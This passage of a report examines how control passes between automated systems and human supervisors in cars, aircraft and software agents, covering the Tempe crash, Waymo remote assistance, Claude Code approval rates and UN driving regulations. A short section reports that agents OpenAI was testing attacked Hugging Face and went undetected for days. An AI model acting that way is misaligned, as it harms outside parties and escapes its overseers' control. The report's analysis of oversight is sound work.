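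The simulator tests behind the classification moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the faulty sensor, so the pilots had no stall warning or conflicting readings to distract them. The tests of a full-authority failure covered only the 0.6-degree limit, not the 2.5-degree one. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement.

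The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement as separate safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft. All three can also occur with a learned controller. The main difference is that a learned controller is harder to repair. Engineers could trace each MCAS movement to a written rule and a sensor reading and then change the rule, whereas retraining a network to remove one fault may alter its behaviour elsewhere.

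### Tempe: a safety driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated driving system controlled the steering and speed, and a safety driver could override it at any time. Developers of such systems use trained networks to recognise what the sensors detect, and the failure began at this step.

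According to the NTSB, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. About six seconds before the crash, the driver looked down towards a phone on which she was streaming a television programme. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

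The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. It said the driver failed to notice the pedestrian because of her prolonged distraction, which it called a typical effect of complacency about automation. She had been supervising the car in automated mode for about 19 minutes, on a route she had already driven once that evening.

The system detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the driver instead, even though only the system could still act in time. But braking can make an unavoidable crash less severe. When the system detected the crash, the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour and was about 21 metres from the pedestrian. If it had begun braking at 7 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of that detection, it would have hit her at about 21 miles per hour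 or less.

Uber had also switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but the company rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the emergency braking, put a second person back in the car and started monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It made these changes together, so no one could tell from later experience how much each one helped.

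### Supervised driving with learned policies

Far more people now supervise automated driving in their own cars than in test vehicles. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. That is longer than most average takeover times in simulators, so many of these drivers probably had time to act but were not watching.

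These figures cover only crashes, so they can't show what share of drivers pay attention or whether the same people would have crashed less often without Autopilot.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is closer to the learned controllers in this report. Since 2024, Tesla has said that a single neural network trained on video handles the system's city driving. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the system fails, because many drivers never file one.

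The investigation covers, among other things, whether drivers had any warning and enough time to respond. Suppose a car waiting at a red light starts to accelerate at 2 m/s² and has to travel 4 metres to enter the crossing traffic. The driver has two seconds to notice, decide and brake. An attentive driver might manage this, but might also lose the first second wondering whether the light has changed.

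#### Why counting interventions misleads

Companies and drivers often measure progress by how far a car travels between interventions. California has long required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated mode ends because the technology fails or the test driver must take over for safety. The numbers depend on where the cars drive, how cautious the drivers are and which interventions the company considers necessary for safety, so a company can improve its figure by driving more miles on empty motorways.

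A less attentive driver can also improve the figure, because the count includes only the failures that somebody noticed. And the distance between interventions can rise without making the car and its driver any safer together:

| | Before an update | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| The policy needs an intervention | Every 1,000 miles | Every 10,000 miles |
| Interventions needed to prevent a crash | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
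| Share of those that the driver misses | 5% | 50% |
| Resulting crashes | 1 in 2 million miles | 1 in 2 million miles |

In this invented example, the policy makes dangerous errors one-tenth as often, but the driver relies on it more and misses ten times as large a share of them. The crash rate is unchanged, but someone looking only at the distance between interventions would infer a large gain in safety.

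A more useful record would describe each intervention and include an estimate of what would have happened without it, for example from replaying the situation in simulation. These replays reveal some of the failures that people prevented, but they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and they can't cover failures that nobody recorded.

### Driverless fleets and their remote staff

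A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take control back, so its developers have to give the learned controller and its fallback systems full authority over the driving. Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes data on its crashes. In a paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its researchers compared these crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though the second figure is based on very few crashes.

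Comparing Waymo's injury rates with those of human drivers gives much better evidence than disengagement counts, because injuries matter in themselves and don't depend on a test driver's judgement. It is still not a controlled experiment, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and its researchers had to adjust the human figures for differences in location and for unreported crashes. Even if the comparison is right, it applies to the whole service, including sensors, maintenance and limits on where the cars may go, so it does not show how the same policy would perform in a private car that relies on its owner to take over.

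A system with a low crash rate can still make systematic errors. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal while children are getting on or off. Such an error does not appear in injury statistics until a child is hurt.

#### Advice without control

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about something, such as whether a road is closed, it can send a question and camera images to remote staff. They can answer the question or suggest a path, but they do not normally steer or brake, and the software can reject their suggestion. In the terms used earlier, this is neither shared nor traded control, because the staff supply information and the car keeps control.

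When remote staff answer a car's questions instead of steering it, a late reply keeps the car waiting but doesn't delay a steering correction. The car still needs a fallback controller. At 15 metres per second, it travels 75 metres in the five seconds that someone might need to look at the images and reply, so it must be able to stop safely without an answer.

Stopping may cause problems if many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that this was right. According to the company, a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

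If 1,000 cars each send remote staff one question every ten hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, the work occupies less than one person on average. If a power cut makes every car send a question every ten minutes, it occupies 50 people. An operator can't set its remote staffing from average demand alone, because a single event can make the whole fleet need help at once.

### Software agents in use

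Unlike drivers, people who supervise software agents can choose whether to make the agent wait for approval before each action or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. These options correspond to the verified and supervised levels in the scheme by Basich and colleagues.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interrupting an agent, which pauses or stops it, from taking over its work. A person who takes over can do the work directly, for example in the web browser that OpenAI's Operator agent was using, or carry out selected steps of the agent's plan. Some systems also let people write rules for when the agent must ask for approval.

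Operator also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, in which the agent worked only while the user directly supervised it. Feng and colleagues compare this with the requirement that Tesla drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and warn that people may be present without paying attention.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Feng and colleagues point out that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish the current step, and how to reverse recent actions safely. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The Ethiopian crew had a similar problem, because switching off MCAS did not move the stabiliser back.

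#### How often people approve and interrupt

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | More than 40% |
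| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

According to Blockchain News, the two rows use different units. A session can contain many turns, so adding or dividing the percentages would not give an overall rate of supervision.

The two trends are consistent with users replacing approval in advance with intervention when needed. But the rise in interruptions does not prove that experienced users are more watchful. Users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action before the agent takes it, so interrupting is their main way to object. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or interrupt to change their instructions rather than to stop an error. And users who had bad experiences may have quit before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remain may not be typical.

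Changes in settings also explain part of the pattern. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, notes that Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so some users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start but learned only later how.

The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth across new model releases and concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them. That may be right, but the length of a turn does not show whether the work was correct, and an agent can also run for 45 minutes because it is stuck.

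The agent starts many of the handbacks. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. This is encouraging if the agent asks at the right moments, but we can't tell that from a count of questions. As with the learned handback rules, the important cases are those where the agent should have asked but didn't.

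#### What a high approval rate means

When the agent asks for permission, people nearly always grant it. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) credits Anthropic with the finding that users approved 97% of prompts for single commands, and calls such prompts rubber stamps. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives 93%. The two figures may come from different periods or counting methods.

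Neither figure alone shows that people approve without thinking. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all 20 and, by mistake, 10 harmless ones. A careless reviewer refuses 30 commands at random and, on average, lets through more than 19 of the harmful ones. Both approve 97% of the commands. To tell the reviewers apart, researchers would have to know which commands were harmful. They could perhaps insert harmless test commands that look dangerous and record how many of these each reviewer refuses.

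An approval prompt has an advantage over an interruption because it comes before the action. If an agent deletes a file within a second of deciding to, a person can prevent the deletion only if the agent asks first. But if the agent asks about everything, a programmer might get 200 prompts a day. Spending five seconds on each would take about 17 minutes, which gives the programmer a strong incentive to spend one second instead.

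#### When nobody knows that control is needed

These usage figures describe people who are working with an agent and can see what it does, but an agent may also act where nobody is watching. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI moved to contain the agents a week after the attack had ended.

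## How regulations set the conditions for handing control back

Regulators have to decide how long a driver gets to take back control, even if researchers decline to recommend a time budget. They also have to decide how to check that the driver is ready and what the car does if nobody responds. WP.29, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) whose members include countries far outside Europe, makes many of these decisions for road vehicles.

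### Automated lane keeping: a request, ten seconds and a stop

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 cars that keep to their lane on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. It first limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must remain able to take over.

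The system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. A car that travels at 30 metres per second for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers about 410 metres. The request must be visible and also use sound or touch. Within four seconds, it must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel. Zhang and colleagues' review supports using sound or touch, since drivers responded sooner to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request.

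The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver doesn't, it may begin an automatic stop no earlier than ten seconds after the request started, unless there is a severe failure. Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in simulator studies, and in the earlier log-normal example, only about one driver in 16,000 would need longer. But those times only measure how long drivers take to make their first input. Drivers in Lv and colleagues' study needed about eight seconds on average to steer steadily after a fast transfer, so a slower-than-average driver could easily need more than ten.

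The driver also gets the ten seconds only if the system detects that it has reached its limits. If a policy follows a tar seam instead of the lane marking without detecting the error, it issues no takeover request, and the driver still has only about two seconds to react.

#### Checking that somebody is there

The system must request a handback if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If fewer than two such signs have appeared in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must request a handback.

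If a driver loses consciousness without leaving the seat, a system that uses all the time allowed for detection and warning, then waits the minimum ten seconds, would begin stopping the car about 55 seconds later. At 130 km/h, the car would have travelled about 2 kilometres by then.

These checks can detect an absent or sleeping driver, but a driver holding a phone can pass them, even though handheld devices slow takeovers. The regulation requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own displays when it requests a handback, but the car can't switch off the driver's phone.

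#### What counts as taking over

After the system requests a handback, the driver can take control by holding the steering wheel if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or if their head movement is directed mainly at the driving task. This check stops a driver who is still reading from taking control by grabbing the wheel, but the ground-robot experiment showed that people can look in the right place without understanding the situation.

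A driver can also override the system without a takeover request. Steering overrides it when the driver exceeds a minimum force for a minimum time. The manufacturer sets these thresholds to prevent accidental overrides, and they must also account for whether the driver is attentive. Braking harder than the system does overrides its control of speed. For the car following the tar seam, any minimum steering time uses up part of the driver's two seconds.

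The regulation lets the system reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This permits the intervention in Trautman's example, where a startled driver jerks the wheel, but it carries the same risk if the system has misread the road.

If nobody takes over, the system switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take control during the stop. At that rate, stopping from 30 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds, and the car may end up in a lane with moving traffic. The safety of the stop depends on the traffic behind as well as on the software.

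### The reference driver

Regulation 157 also contains a mathematical model of a "competent and careful" driver. Engineers use it to decide which collisions the automated system must be able to avoid, not to predict how a person will behave after a handback.

In one scenario, another car cuts in from the next lane. The modelled driver starts to assess the risk when that car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). If the modelled driver would avoid the crash, the automated system must too.

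Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second slower. The table compares the reference driver with a person who brakes equally hard, but only after the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

| Driver | Distance closed before braking | Distance closed while braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 11.5 m | 9.5 m | 21 m |
| Person taking over | 27.2 m | 9.5 m | 37 m |

If the gap is 25 metres, the reference driver avoids the crash, so the machine must as well. But a person taking over from the machine would hit the other car before touching the brake. A regulator who used the reference driver to set the time allowed for a handback would therefore make it much too short.

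Judging by the real crashes and near-crashes that Markkula and colleagues studied, a driver who is already watching could plausibly take 1.15 seconds to start braking. But the regulation uses a fixed delay, so it omits the effect of urgency, which the research models of braking include.

### Driver assistance: responsibility never moves

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the EU has published as part of its own vehicle rules, covers Level 2 systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The driver stays in charge throughout, so legally these systems never hand control back. The driver can intervene at any time with the brakes, accelerator, steering or transmission controls.

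The system must check the driver's attention because, as the introduction to the regulation puts it, "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it. This is the complacency problem from the simulator studies. The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver doesn't respond to its warnings, the system must stop the car.

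UNECE acknowledges that these systems cannot directly detect mental disengagement, such as daydreaming with one's eyes on the road. A camera might have detected that the safety driver in Tempe was looking down towards a phone, but it would be less useful with a driver who watches the car approach a red light and assumes it will stop.

That case matters because some Level 2 systems can start manoeuvres themselves. Designers must aim to make those manoeuvres follow traffic rules, but UNECE accepts that the rules vary too much for full compliance and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. The failure-detection experiments only weakly support this assumption because their participants expected failures.

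Keeping the driver responsible throughout avoids having to work out who was in control when the system reached its limits. However, it makes a driver who has two seconds to catch an error as responsible as one who has ten.

### The framework adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two parallel sets of rules for systems that do all the driving under defined conditions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News (2026), UNECE said it aimed to prevent "fragmented national approaches".

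#### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on the dates partly because the two texts follow different procedures. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice to member countries (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

GTR 26 has no equivalent date. Its member countries placed it in the Global Registry on 24 June, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that each country is expected to begin that process, and that a country that finds it can't adopt the rules must explain why in writing. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects GTR 26 to take effect about a month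 after formal notification, but the UN records don't support such a date for either text.

#### With and without a person to fall back on

The framework distinguishes two kinds of function, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. An ADSF-1 function relies on a "fallback user" who takes over when asked, and an ADSF-2 function works without one. Before an ADSF-1 function transfers control, it must check that the fallback user is ready. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a controlled stop.

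A clarification proposed by the standards body SAE, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would apply the same stopping standard to driving functions with and without a fallback user. After leaving its permitted conditions, either kind of function would aim for a safe, lawful stopping place. This is more demanding than stopping in the lane, and it makes sense given the evidence that some people will miss even a good takeover request.

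The framework still judges the machine against a "competent and careful human driver". According to a March session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This lets regulators consider a learned policy's particular weaknesses, but the quality of their assessment depends on which failures the manufacturer thought to examine.

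Draft guidance would also have manufacturers test their systems with representative users, not only engineers, according to the drafting papers in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This would address a weakness of the flight trials, which relied on expert pilots.

#### Who is ready, and who decides?

The readiness check includes where the person is looking. Drafting papers from the spring list the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display as relevant areas. Under them, a glance at one of these areas may be enough in some situations. As in Regulation 157, the check measures gaze direction and does not measure what the person has understood.

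Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, asked for stricter conditions in October. Their change requests, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), are proposals and not law. They would:

- require the person to be physically able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handback
- suspend entertainment provided by the vehicle when the handback begins
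- start the fallback stop if the person isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out and the system started the handback
- make the system reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and let it increase its control again if the vehicle responds unsafely

The requirement for an appropriate response matches the experimental evidence most closely, because it tests what the person does with the controls. The gradual transfer is also consistent with Lv and colleagues' results, though they tested it only with working automation. If a learned policy is causing the danger, letting it take back control could undo a correct override.

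For ADSF-2 vehicles that still have manual controls, another request would let the system begin a handback only if it determines that the person is available to drive. This would keep a sleepy passenger from taking over at motorway speed, but would also make a person's right to control depend on the machine's assessment of them. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, reported in May that the drafts went further and listed disabling the manual controls during automated driving as a possible safeguard against misuse. Regulation 171, by contrast, lets the driver intervene at any time.

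There is a case for both approaches. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road and may see that the policy has misread the lane. A passenger in an ADSF-2 vehicle has no duty to watch, so a sudden grab at the wheel is more likely to be a mistake. The risk is greatest when a passenger happens to notice a real failure that the vehicle has missed.

National law still has to settle who is responsible. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives while its automation is engaged, and protects the person in the vehicle from liability for most offences arising from the driving. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal terms, notes that the full scheme is not yet in operation.

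#### Systems that change themselves

According to the Mondaq article, the new framework assumes that the software will not learn inside the vehicle in ways that change how it drives in real time. This assumption is weaker than the prohibition described in the article's heading. In the F-15 flights, the network's continued learning made the aircraft's handling vary from flight to flight, which illustrates why regulators might want such a condition.

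Manufacturers can still retrain a policy outside the car and install it as a software update, provided they have a controlled process for updates. The driver's knowledge of the car can therefore go out of date overnight.

The framework does not yet resolve the problems specific to end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to choosing a manoeuvre. In an October paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised the concern that regulators cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the working group first identify the issues and then consider specific requirements.

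### Aviation

Aviation authorities have been slower to give learned systems authority over an aircraft. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where a failure would do less harm, and keeps responsibility with people.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one but excludes those that keep learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA proposed for comment its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which again cover assistance and teamwork rather than systems that act largely on their own. The proposal does not authorize putting a learned controller in charge of an airliner.

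Under US rules, the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. Each pilot must be able to disconnect an airliner's autopilot quickly, and the autopilot must not create a hazard if the pilots push against it through the controls. But the FAA certifies Airbus aircraft with their hard limits, so final authority over the flight does not mean unlimited authority over every control surface.

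EASA also considered whether one pilot could fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other rested. Research it published in 2025 concluded that, with present cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included pilot incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking and grogginess after waking. Air France 447 was already out of normal flight when the captain returned to the cockpit from his rest.
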